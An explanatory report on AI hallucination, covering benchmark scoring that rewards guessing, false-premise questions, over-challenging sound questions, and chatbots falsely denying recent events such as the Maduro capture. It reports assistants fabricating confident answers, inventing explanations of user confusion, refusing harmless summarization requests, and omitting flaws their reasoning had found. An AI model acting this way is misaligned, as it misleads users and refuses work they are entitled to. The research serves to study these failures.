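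Fabrication is still avoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never invent anything if it answered from a fixed list of facts and otherwise replied "I don't know." Developers also train their models further after the first stage, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues try to explain in the second half of their paper why that training has not solved the problem.

### Why guessing pays

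Developers judge their models by benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined work this way. The tenth gives partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" may still score lower than a decent answer with made-up details.

Under this kind of grading, a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. A model that is 5 percent sure of a date gets 0.05 points on average by giving it and zero by abstaining. Students also guess in exams, and Kalai and colleagues note that their bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn".

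A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points and abstaining earns 0. If the model's answer is correct with probability *p*, then

expected score from answering = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *c*.

This is above zero when *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *c*. Kalai and colleagues choose a confidence threshold *t* and set the penalty at *c* = *t*/(1 − *t*). The condition becomes

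*p*/(1 − *p*) > *t*/(1 − *t*),

and because *x*/(1 − *x*) rises as *x* rises, this is the same as *p* > *t*. The model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. At *t* = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and at *t* = 0.9 it is 9. (For *t* = 0.75, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

Now suppose that a model is 30 percent confident that the Nova 5 will come out in October 2027.

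| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for "October 2027" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.30 | Answer |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.07 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | −0.40 | Abstain |
| 75% | 3 | −1.80 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −6.00 | Abstain |

Instead of answering "October 2027" or abstaining, the model can give a wider range of dates. If it is 80 percent confident that the phone will come out in the second half of 2027, it can say that even at a threshold of 75 percent. Kalai and colleagues want a model to give the most useful answer that meets the threshold, which is often a less precise one.

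The rule does not specify the threshold. Ideally, the penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the user. They propose stating a threshold in each test's instructions instead, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. A low threshold may be acceptable for a phone launch, since a buyer who waits an extra month loses little, but a voter registration deadline calls for a much higher one. A single penalty for all wrong answers also cannot account for the direction of an error. Giving a deadline that is too late, as in the Michigan case, can keep someone from voting, while giving one that is too early only makes them hurry.

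Web search doesn't remove the incentive. If a search finds no official date, a test without penalties still rewards a guess.

The mathematics is simple and hard to dispute, but it is less certain how much of the fabrication in real products comes from these incentives. The argument shows what a model would do if its developer trained it to score as high as possible on such tests, but developers also have other goals, and customers complain about invented policies. If the benchmarks alone determined how often models guess, models from different companies would probably guess about equally often.

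### How often current models guess

In fact, they differ a great deal. The testing firm Artificial Analysis makes the same argument about incentives, and Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced a benchmark, AA-Omniscience, that penalizes wrong answers. The original version, described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, had 6,000 questions from six fields, and an update in October 2026 removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate" as

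wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports how often models give a wrong answer among the questions they don't get right. The rate was 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put it at 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The comparison between companies is not exact because the OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort and the Google models at high effort. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

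The benchmark's questions cover general facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering, not future events, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59 percent may not apply to release dates for unannounced products. A model may half remember the established answers to the benchmark's questions, but an unannounced launch has no date to remember, and models might guess about it more or less often.

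The rate is also a share of only the questions a model did not answer correctly, though it is easy to mistake for a share of all answers. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 percent of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 11 percent of the remaining 42 percent, or about 5 percent of all questions. For Claude Opus 5.5, the published scores imply that about 65 percent of all answers were correct and 17 percent were wrong. Claude answered more questions correctly, but it also gave between three and four times as many wrong answers.

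Which model scores highest depends on the penalty for wrong answers. The benchmark's main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, equivalent to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50 percent. The rounded published figures allow the same answers to be scored with other penalties.

| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 48 | about −91 |
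| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 54 | about 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 46 | about 29 |

Claude comes first when wrong answers carry no penalty, as on most benchmarks, and Argon comes first when the threshold is 90 percent. The models might abstain more often if the prompt stated the larger penalty, so the last column describes these particular answers and not the best each model could do.

How often models guess can also change quickly from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut the guessing rate from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose only modestly. On the updated questions, the rate was 50 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 59 percent for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The large drop between the first two models, with little gain in accuracy, suggests that a model's willingness to guess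 is partly separate from what it knows, and that developers can change it, perhaps by rewarding abstention in training.

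## Do assistants notice when a question assumes something that is not confirmed?

When Tom's Hardware asked chatbots to choose between graphics cards that did not exist, the question assumed the cards were real. Questions about future events often contain this kind of assumption, which linguists call a presupposition. Someone who asks "Why was the Nova 4 delayed?" assumes that the Nova 4, the invented phone from the earlier examples, was delayed. One sign of a presupposition is that it remains when the speaker admits to not knowing the answer. "I don't know why the Nova 4 was delayed" still implies a delay, whereas "I don't know whether the Nova 4 was delayed" does not.

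Premise acceptance means answering as if a question's assumption were true, without checking it. If a user asks why a product was delayed when no delay has been confirmed, an assistant that blames a chip shortage accepts the premise and also fabricates a reason. An assistant that abstains by saying "I don't know why it was delayed" still accepts the premise and leaves the user believing there was a delay.

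The right response depends on what is wrong with the premise. If the Nova 4 came out in October 2026 as announced, the question "Why is the Nova 4 delayed?" has a false premise, and the assistant should correct it. A premise can also be out of date. If the manufacturer postponed the phone in October and released it in November, the same question was sound in October but is outdated by 6 December. Sometimes nobody can know yet whether a premise is true. A user who asks on 6 December what companies must do once a court has blocked the law due in January assumes a ruling that may never come.

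An assistant with a May 2026 cutoff and no web search cannot tell whether the Nova 4's delay is ongoing, has ended or never happened. Most benchmarks avoid this problem by using only premises that are false and will stay false.

### How researchers built the questions

FalseQA (Hu et al., 2023) is a set of human-written questions with plainly false premises, such as "How many eyes does the sun have?" Early language models often answered such questions as if they made sense. Newer models handle them easily, so researchers needed subtler questions, according to *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025).

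CREPE, also from 2023, uses questions that people really asked on ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Annotators found false presuppositions in about a quarter of them. One person asked how power plants store electric current, which they don't do. The questions with and without false presuppositions come from the same forum and period, so a model can't easily tell them apart by style. But most of the questions are about science and technology, where facts rarely change.

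A third dataset from that year, (QA)², takes its questions from search engine queries, such as "When is Steven Universe Season 5 coming to Hulu?" Shafiei and colleagues object that a premise like this may become true later, which makes the dataset less suitable for testing lasting falsehoods. But that is a good reason to include such questions when testing an assistant that people ask about releases, because it may need to correct the premise one month and give a date the next.

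Shafiei and colleagues designed their own benchmark to contain falsehoods that take several steps to find. They collected 15 Wikipedia pages for each combination of seven countries and ten subjects. A Claude model extracted facts from each page and used them to write questions. An expert then chose ten questions per combination, 700 in all, rewriting some and checking that each contained something false in general, not just according to the page. One question asks which Iranian wrestler won the 125 kg freestyle gold at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. The model being tested has to identify these as the 2016 Games and then recognize that no Iranian won that event.

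All six models tested did poorly. Each question offers three plausible wrong answers and "I do not know", which is the only correct choice. A model that spots the false premise therefore gets the same point as one that knows nothing about wrestling. This matters because, as the Nova 4 example shows, "I don't know" can leave a false premise uncorrected.

The main recent studies of false premises still rely mostly on premises that will always be false, which are convenient because the answer key stays correct for years. FreshQA, a benchmark about changing facts, is closer to the questions people ask about events.

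### How often do small models answer anyway?

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested the language model that Apple lets app developers use on its devices. The model has about 3 billion parameters and runs without a server, so there is often no second system to catch an error. The researchers asked it 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about a property of something that does not exist, and 150 ordinary questions it could answer.

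The model declined or challenged 30.9 percent of the false-premise questions. It gave made-up answers to the other 69.1 percent, with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. It refused 0.7 percent of the ordinary questions (one in 150). This second refusal rate matters because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the false-premise questions.

Three other models of similar size did much better on the same false-premise questions. The rate of confident made-up answers was 26.4 percent for Google's Gemma 3 4B, 12.7 percent for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and 7.3 percent for Mistral's Ministral 3B. A small model therefore doesn't have to accept most false premises. The comparison is uneven, though, because Apple's model ran on a laptop and had to give its answers in a fixed structure, while the others ran on a hosted service. The grading program also looked for set patterns,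 so it may have missed some refusals or objections that were worded unusually.

Apple's model refused 18.4 percent of harmless requests to summarize texts such as emails and news articles, while the other three refused none. Its low refusal rate therefore does not mean that it is generally willing to help. Making it more cautious overall would probably lead it to refuse more harmless requests without teaching it to recognize a false premise.

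### Why confidence is a poor warning

Developers could use a model's confidence to detect questions with false premises if the model were less sure of its answers to them. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested this on 500 sound and 500 false-premise questions from CREPE, using five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

The study uses a measure called AUROC, which is the probability that the signal marks a randomly chosen false-premise question as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect signal gives 1.

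Wagner recorded the probability each model assigned to the words of its own answer and its uncertainty over the first word. Even with a simple classifier trained on these two signals, the AUROC for telling questions with false premises from sound ones was only 0.50 to 0.58, where 0.50 is chance. The models answered both kinds of question about equally fluently.

This is understandable, because confidence of this kind measures how easily an answer follows from the question. Component shortages have delayed many real phones, so "because of a component shortage" follows naturally from "Why was the Nova 4 delayed?" whether or not it was delayed. On another set of questions, Wagner found that confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but it hardly separated wrong answers to answerable questions from answers to unanswerable ones.

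Asking the models directly whether the question was sound worked somewhat better. Four of them scored 0.64 to 0.67, but the fifth scored 0.43, which is worse than chance. One of the Qwen models gave sound questions an average soundness score of 0.93 and false-premise questions 0.84, so it judged nearly all of them sound.

The best signals came from inside the models. Classifiers that read the models' internal numbers before the answer reached 0.69 to 0.73, and a simpler comparison of averages reached 0.74 to 0.78. A classifier that saw only the words of the question managed 0.59. The models thus hold some information about false premises that their answers do not reveal, but not enough for reliable detection. (On an easier benchmark the internal signal reached 0.97 to 0.99, but the words alone gave 0.87 there, because the unanswerable questions were about different topics.)

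Confidence worked much better for questions about countries with invented names. In the one model Wagner tested on them, it separated these from questions about real countries with an AUROC of 0.90. An unfamiliar name lowers a model's confidence, which could help with a wholly invented product. It probably wouldn't help with a product like the Ryzen 9 9950X3D, whose name continued a familiar series, and is even less likely to help with an invented delay to a real phone.

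Users also have little to help them spot the errors. Pandey and colleagues compared Apple's confident right and wrong answers on 15 visible features, including length, hedging and stated confidence. A classifier using all 15 reached an AUROC of only 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

Their remedy is to ask the same question several times and abstain if the answers disagree. In their test, this reduced confident made-up answers from 75 percent to 3 percent, but it required extra computation and led to more abstentions. It works when the made-up answer changes each time, as with DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Kalai's birthday. It may fail when a pattern leads to the same made-up answer every time, such as another October launch for the next Nova phone. It also won't expose an outdated plan, because the old date appears many times in the model's training data.

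### Recognizing a problem and answering anyway

A model may also have the information it needs but not use it. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied questions that have no valid answer under the rules of mathematics or programming. For example, the cotangent of −540 degrees is undefined, but a model may reply that it is 0.

A model's internal state can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Du and Hu looked for a single direction in this space that separates impossible questions from answerable ones before the model has written anything. They found one in each of 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, with an average AUROC of 0.94.

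They then compared it with the direction that earlier research had linked to refusing harmful requests. The cosine of the angle between the two directions averaged 0.087, where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are at right angles, so they had very little in common. Du and Hu conclude that the models represent the impossibility internally, but the signal does not reach the mechanism that produces refusals.

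To test whether the first direction affects behavior, they pushed the model's internal state along it while the model was writing. In a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, the strongest push on programming questions made the model switch from answering to objecting in 35.4 percent of cases. Random pushes had almost no effect, and a push the other way made the model answer questions it had previously objected to. These results are better evidence than a correlation, but they varied between models, and the researchers relied on language models to help label the answers.

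Du and Hu deliberately distinguish impossible questions from questions with false premises, which they used only in a side test, and from questions that the available evidence doesn't settle. This distinction matters for events because a model can work out from trigonometry that the cotangent is undefined, but it can't work out from any rule whether a manufacturer postponed a phone in September. The model may have no internal information for recognizing whether a premise about the gap period is false.

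Researchers can sometimes see the same failure in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) gave 11 models flawed requests for recommendations and, for the seven models where it was possible, compared the reasoning with the final answer. When the reasoning had identified a flaw, the answer left it out 27 percent of the time, so better detection would not have helped in those cases unless the model also told the user about the flaw.

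### Requests for real-time or future information

RPCBench includes false premises and some that a model cannot check. It has 4,623 flawed requests about films, news, local businesses, sports goods and books. Each comes with data about the user and the available items, and the model has to notice the flaw by itself.

One category contains 430 requests that depend on real-time, outside or future information missing from the supplied data. In one example, a user is choosing between two pairs of volleyball knee pads. In the sound version of the request, the user asks which pair is cheaper in the catalog, which lists both prices. In the flawed version, the user asks which pair is on a flash sale for the next two hours at a nearby shop.

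On average, the 11 models detected 76.8 percent of flawed requests in a group that combines this category with requests for details that the catalog never records, such as the reading time of a news article. This was the highest detection rate among the four main groups of flaws, though the rates for the two combined categories may differ. Models detected only 10 percent of requests that were too vague to have a single answer, and 51.5 percent of flawed requests overall. But the combined group also had the highest rate of serious fabrication, with models using invented facts or facts from outside the supplied data in 17.9 percent of responses.

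The high detection rate may not carry over to ordinary questions about events. A question about a flash sale in the next two hours obviously requires live information, and the model's catalog clearly has none. The question "Why was the Nova 4 delayed?" contains no similar clue that information is missing.

Chen and colleagues also tested models on 400 pairs of sound and flawed requests. The models wrongly reported a problem in only 24 of 4,400 responses to the sound requests, or 0.55 percent. One likely reason is that they could compare each request with data available to them.

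Anthropic no longer always includes false premises in the tests it publishes of its own models. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on them, as does an earlier card. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the April card, reports that Mythos Preview rejected false premises honestly in 80 percent of cases, compared with 76 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7 percent for the small Claude Haiku 4.5. (The original chart's caption calls these dishonesty rates, probably by mistake, since that would make the smallest model the most honest.) Anthropic had made the test harder, so these figures are not comparable with earlier ones.

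The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 lists no false-premise test. The card's honesty section reports results on AA-Omniscience and MASK, which checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Neither test measures whether a model notices a mistaken assumption in a question.

Two other tests in the card are more relevant to this question. In one, a colleague supplies a computer command that would not have worked and asks for something similar, and the model should read the documentation before running anything. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored close to the maximum. In the other, the model analyzes a dataset that contains a planted flaw or that existing code handles wrongly, and Opus 5 pointed out the problem every time. In both tests, the model could find the error by examining the material it had, so the results are weak evidence of how it handles a premise it cannot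 check.

### What happens when an assistant challenges every premise?

Instructing an assistant to look for false assumptions can make it challenge sound questions too. Wagner tested this instruction on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using 120 false-premise and 120 sound questions from CREPE. Without the instruction, the model did not explicitly challenge any of them. With it, the model challenged 74 percent of the false-premise questions, but also 57 percent of the sound ones. For example, it objected that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. A Qwen model challenged 76 percent of the false-premise questions and 78 percent of the sound ones, so its objections did not help identify false premises.

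These rates are worse than they look, because most real questions have no false premise. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) examined 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and found false premises in about 13. The sample is small, so the true share could well be anywhere from 8 to 21 percent. At 13 percent, 130 of every 1,000 questions would have a false premise and 870 would not. The Llama model would rightly challenge 96 and wrongly challenge 496, so about five out of six of its objections would be mistaken.

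Wagner improved on this by giving the instruction only when a signal inside the model suggested a false premise. Llama then challenged 42 percent of the false premises and 14 percent of the sound ones. If 13 percent of questions again had a false premise, about two out of three objections would still be mistaken. A justified objection can also contain a wrong correction. When the models received the instruction with every question, Llama objected with the right correction for only 47 percent of false premises and Qwen for 61 percent, according to an automatic comparison with CREPE's reference corrections.

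Wang and colleagues studied the same trade-off more widely, across four benchmarks and several model families. They compared answering directly with methods that add a premise check. Some first ask the model whether the question contains a false assumption, some list the assumptions and check each one, and some automatically search for a better prompt.

A judge model scored every answer from 1 to 5. For a false-premise question, 1 meant ignoring or repeating the falsehood and 5 meant correcting it clearly. For a sound question, 1 meant claiming that the premise was false and 5 meant answering normally. Wang and colleagues then combined the averages according to how common each kind of question is:

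overall score = 0.13 × score on false premises + 0.87 × score on sound questions.

The table shows results for Gemini 3 Flash, a fast Google model, on cancer questions that it answered without outside sources. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to the published scores.

| Method | False premises with top score | Sound questions with top score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
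| Plain answering | 29% | 100% | 4.63 |
| Asking first about false assumptions | 92% | 5% | 1.66 |
| Prompt tuned on false premises only | 97% | 21% | 2.86 |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds | 50% | 96% | 4.65 |

The two methods that corrected nearly all the false premises also treated most sound questions as faulty. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model for the task made it reject every sound cancer question.

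Wang and colleagues trace the problem to fact-checking. When they gave Gemini individual assumptions from the cancer questions without sources, it rejected 93 percent of the false ones but accepted only 33 percent of the true ones. A checker that rejected everything would catch every false assumption, so the 93 percent alone is almost no evidence that Gemini can tell true from false. The model appears to treat an assumption it can't confirm as false. When they let it reason first, it accepted only 22 percent of the true ones.

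Web search helped with simpler facts about people and works, where Gemini accepted 76 percent of the true assumptions, but it did not remove the trade-off. With search, asking first about false assumptions led to normal answers for 99 percent of the sound cancer questions, but to full corrections for only 28 percent of the false premises, about as many as with plain answering.

Wang and colleagues conclude that plain answering is the best method overall. Their scores also suggest that, at least for Gemini on the cancer questions, premise checking does not have to ruin the answers to sound questions if developers tune it on those as well. The prompt tuned on both kinds of question scores about the same as plain answering, even when averaged over all settings with and without sources, and it corrects many more false premises.

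The room for improvement also depends on the subject. On the search queries in (QA)², Gemini with web search and no special instructions fully corrected 82 percent of false premises and answered 99 percent of questions with valid premises normally. The cancer questions instead come from common myths.

The formula weights an unjustified objection the same as a missed falsehood, which won't suit every question. Given the scores in the table, the prompt tuned only on false premises would beat plain answering if points lost on false premises counted about six times as much as points lost on sound questions. The scores for sound questions measure only whether the model treated the question as sound, not whether it answered correctly.

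The tendency to reject whatever can't be confirmed is especially harmful for recent events. If the manufacturer postponed the Nova 4 in September, an assistant with a May cutoff has no record of it. An assistant that challenges every unconfirmed premise would falsely tell the user that there was no delay.

An assistant that reports the April plan and says it knows nothing about a delay neither accepts nor rejects the premise. Wang and colleagues, however, give a 3 to an answer that only expresses doubt about a premise, whether the premise is true or false. That is reasonable for their questions, where the facts were available to check. But a developer who tuned an assistant on such scores would teach it to choose between accepting the delay and denying it.

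## Why do assistants deny events that have already happened, and does web search help?

Early on Saturday, 3 January 2026, American forces attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump announced the operation on social media hours later (Fortune, 2026). Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, WIRED asked four AI services why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes WIRED's description of its method and two of the answers.

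ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and said that Maduro was still in power. It suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation on social media had confused the user. Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers, also said that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025". In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the AI critic Gary Marcus says that Claude and Gemini avoided the mistake. Both had almost certainly searched the web, since their training text could not cover an event a few hours old. ChatGPT's answer shows no sign of a search.

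WIRED asked each service one question on one morning, using the free, default version of the three chatbots. That is enough to show that false denials can happen in a major product, but not how often they do. When Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours later, the problem had apparently gone.

### When missing information counts as evidence

The version of ChatGPT that WIRED used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, so its training text would have contained nothing about the capture whether or not it happened. That absence was not evidence that the capture had not happened.

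The same inference works well for older events. If a user claims that a foreign army captured a president in 2015, a model that has read millions of pages from 2015 and found no mention of this has a good reason to doubt it. The difference lies in a ratio, called the record factor here:

record factor = p(no record | it happened) / p(no record | it did not happen).

For a world-famous event years before the cutoff, this ratio is close to 0, because the training text would almost certainly mention it. For an event in the gap period, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the missing record is not evidence either way. For an event in the last months before the cutoff, when coverage is thin, the ratio is between 0 and 1. ChatGPT treated a gap of about 15 months as if the ratio were close to 0.

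ChatGPT made two other errors. "Maduro is still in power" was true in September 2024, but ChatGPT presented it as current. It also invented an explanation of how the user had become confused. Gemini gave a similar reply in mid-2025, when broadcasters asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Two astronauts had spent just over nine months on the space station instead of eight days. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) reports in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) that Gemini denied this and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. The astronauts' stay had begun in June 2024, so the knowledge cutoff may not fully explain that denial.

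A developer could prevent false denials by instructing an assistant to believe the user about anything after its cutoff, but the assistant would also accept any false premise about that period. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured this weakness by changing one detail in questions about real BBC stories. One question was who the six survivors of an avalanche were, and the most tempting answer choice described the victims. Even with web search, GPT-5 accepted the false premise in such questions 64 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 20 percent.

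OpenAI's products denied a true premise in January and accepted mostly false ones in February. This may be because the models react to how surprising a premise is. The capture of a president sounded like fiction, while the altered details were unremarkable. Surprise is a good reason for doubt, but the model has to weigh it against how much time has passed since its training data ended and the fact that someone is asking about the event.

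### How likely is it that the user is right?

Bayes' rule combines these considerations. It works with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the question = odds before × question factor × record factor.

The question factor is how many times more likely a user is to ask this question if the event happened than if it did not. In the gap period, the record factor is 1, so it has no effect.

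Suppose a minister has a 1 percent chance of resigning in any given month, and the gap is six months. The chance of a resignation during the gap is 1 − 0.99⁶, or 5.9 percent, which is odds of 0.062. If users are 50 times more likely to ask why the minister resigned when the minister has in fact resigned, the odds rise to 3.1 and the probability to 76 percent. The table repeats this calculation for other invented events.

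| Event and monthly chance | Question factor | 1-month gap | 6-month gap | 18-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A service raises its price (5%) | 50 | 72% | 95% | 99% |
| A minister resigns (1%) | 50 | 34% | 76% | 91% |
| A foreign army captures a president (0.01%) | 50 | 0.5% | 3% | 8% |
| The same capture (0.01%) | 5,000 | 33% | 75% | 90% |

The last two rows differ only in the question factor. For a dramatic event, 5,000 may be more accurate than 50, because millions of people ask about a president's capture after it happens, while very few ask why a president was captured when none has been. A popular hoax lowers the factor because it makes many people ask about something that did not happen.

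Under the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, with a penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer, the assistant should agree that an event has happened only if its probability is above 90 percent, and deny it only if the probability is below 10 percent. Between those values, the best answer is "I can't confirm that." The minister's resignation falls in this range after one month and after six. At the higher question factor, the capture does too, until the gap reaches about 18 months. With ChatGPT's 15-month gap, the capture's probability would have been 88 percent.

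Denial is the best choice in only one row of the table, and that result depends on a question factor that the model cannot measure. Increasing the factor from 50 to 5,000 raises the probability after 18 months from 8 to 90 percent. A false denial may also deserve a larger penalty than 9, because it makes a well-informed user doubt real news.

An assistant that simply agrees with the user, on the other hand, is likely to invent details. Even if it is 95 percent sure that a service raised its price, it doesn't know the new price or the reason, and a user who asks "why" wants those details.

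When an assistant can search the web, finding no report of an event can again be evidence that it didn't happen. Suppose that a search of today's news would find the capture of a president 99 times out of 100 if it had happened. If the search finds nothing, the record factor is 0.01, and a 90 percent probability that the capture happened falls to about 8 percent, so it is reasonable for the assistant to deny it. Finding nothing would be much weaker evidence against a resignation at a village council, which may never have been reported online, or a capture ten minutes ago, which may not have been reported yet.

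### Deciding to search

ChatGPT could search the web on 3 January but apparently did not. The Tow Center, a journalism research center at Columbia University, examined why in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an analysis for CJR. When the center's staff asked ChatGPT WIRED's question again on 5 January, it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concludes that the system was inconsistent about when it searched.

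Searching takes time and computing power, so assistants don't do it for every question. An automated routing system uses the prompt and its context to estimate whether the model can answer from its training. The companies do not disclose how this works. A spokesperson for Perplexity told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". It therefore spent fewer resources on the answer, which may have relied on old data.

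WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior", given the models' cutoffs. The Tow Center calls them a product defect, because the companies advertise search as the remedy for those cutoffs. The Tow Center has the better case, since two competitors answered the same question correctly that morning. Its explanation of the inconsistency is less certain, because nobody outside OpenAI saw the routing decision. Marcus suspects OpenAI patched this particular problem, and by 5 January there was far more news for a search to find.

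Larger tests confirm that models differ widely in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 real user prompts to four models. GPT-5.3 searched the web on 14 percent of them, DeepSeek's model on 58 percent, Grok 4.3 on 77 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83 percent. The researchers also swapped the search instructions of three OpenAI models. With GPT-5.3's instructions, o4-mini searched on 478 prompts instead of 634, still far more than GPT-5.3's 140. A developer's instructions can therefore change how often a model searches, but much of the tendency comes from the model itself.

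More searching did not always help. On the prompts where GPT-5.3 searched, an AI judge rated its factual accuracy at 3.50 out of 5, compared with 2.81 when the researchers turned search off. For Claude, the figures were 3.29 with search and 3.41 without. Most of these prompts were not about recent events, so Claude probably ran many unnecessary searches.

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested when models choose to search. They wrote 200 questions about news stories from 17 and 18 November 2025, and 200 about general knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for over 90 percent of the news questions and only 1 percent of the others. Mistral Small searched for just 20 percent of the news questions, although 38 of its 39 searches led to a correct answer. It often chose "not enough information" when a search would have supplied the answer. An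 instruction to search only for current or obscure facts may have contributed, but Grok received the same instruction.

The two better models also scored higher when a news question contained a clue such as a year or the word "recent". The researchers calculated each score as the share of questions for which the model searched and answered correctly, minus the share on which it failed to act on its ignorance. The two models scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a clue and 0.57 to 0.58 on questions without one. WIRED's question had no such clue, and neither does "Why was the Nova 4 delayed?", about the invented phone from the earlier examples. Users can sometimes avoid the problem by adding the date or asking the assistant to search.

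### Writing the query

Once an assistant decides to search, it has to turn the user's question into search terms. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025, updated with tests from August 2026) tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' cutoffs, such as who currently heads a company. The models answered 61 to 71 percent correctly with their built-in search, and 85 to 91 percent correctly with a separate system that ran Google searches for them. The answers were therefore available on the web, and Kale attributes most of the failures to poorly worded queries and poor choice of sources. The models could search only twice per question, so a bad first query left them one more search.

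Amani and colleagues found that assistants usually shorten the user's message to fewer than 15 words and make later queries more specific, for example by adding exact dates. Adding a date helps if the date is right. A model that treats 2025 as the current year might search for "Nova 4 release 2025" and find pages published before the phone's announcement in April 2026.

A search query can also repeat the user's premise. Suzgun and colleagues describe models that accept a user's version of events and then look for information that fits it. A search for "reasons for Nova 4 delay" will favor pages about delays, including delays to other phones. A search for "Nova 4 launch" could also find a review from someone who bought the phone in October.

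### Reading old pages as if they were new

A search engine may return an April announcement of a product launch alongside an October review of the product, and the assistant has to notice which came later. Both may have been accurate when published, but only the review shows that the launch took place.

The EBU study contains many examples of this failure. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed 2,709 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers and significant inaccuracies in 20 percent. The study lists outdated information among the most common accuracy problems but gives no separate figure for it.

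When asked who the pope was, Copilot named Francis, even though the same answer gave the date of his death in April. It also said that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Gemini described Donald Trump's second term as a possibility, although the White House page it cited showed that he was already president. The Bing chatbot had earlier made the same error about the Avatar sequel, and Google's AI Overviews made a similar one when they got the year wrong.

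The assistants may do better than this in ordinary use, because the journalists asked them to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. The models are also old now. In February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues gave six newer and older chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories, usually within a day of publication. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6 percent right, and the worst, the small GPT-4o mini, got 69 percent. Search helps a great deal with events in the gap period. On the questions about the United States and Canada, accuracy was 89 to 97 percent with search and 51 to 61 percent without it.

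However, users don't normally get five options to choose from, and when the researchers removed the options in a one-day check, accuracy fell by about 16 points. Their prompts also stated the date, which removes one source of confusion.

In 39 percent of the 1,497 errors, the chatbots failed to find enough relevant material, and in another 33 percent they relied on a source with different details. In 8 percent, they overrode what they found with their own reasoning or prior beliefs, so a search does not fully prevent false denials. The researchers attributed only 2 percent to confusion about time, but they think this figure is too low because such confusion often led the chatbots to choose the wrong source. In a further 1.5 percent, the chatbots dropped an important qualifier, for example by treating a proposed law as enacted, which presents a planned event as completed.

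An answer with a link beside it may not have come from the linked page. Amani and colleagues checked assistants' individual claims against all the pages the assistants had retrieved and found no support for at least 15 to 20 percent of them. These unsupported claims were also the least accurate.

### Official announcements and repeated rumors

Search results can also contain made-up events and release dates. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) examined how 13 language models choose between conflicting sources. The models consistently preferred more credible types of source, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse that preference. This is a serious weakness with product rumors, because many websites copy the same leak.

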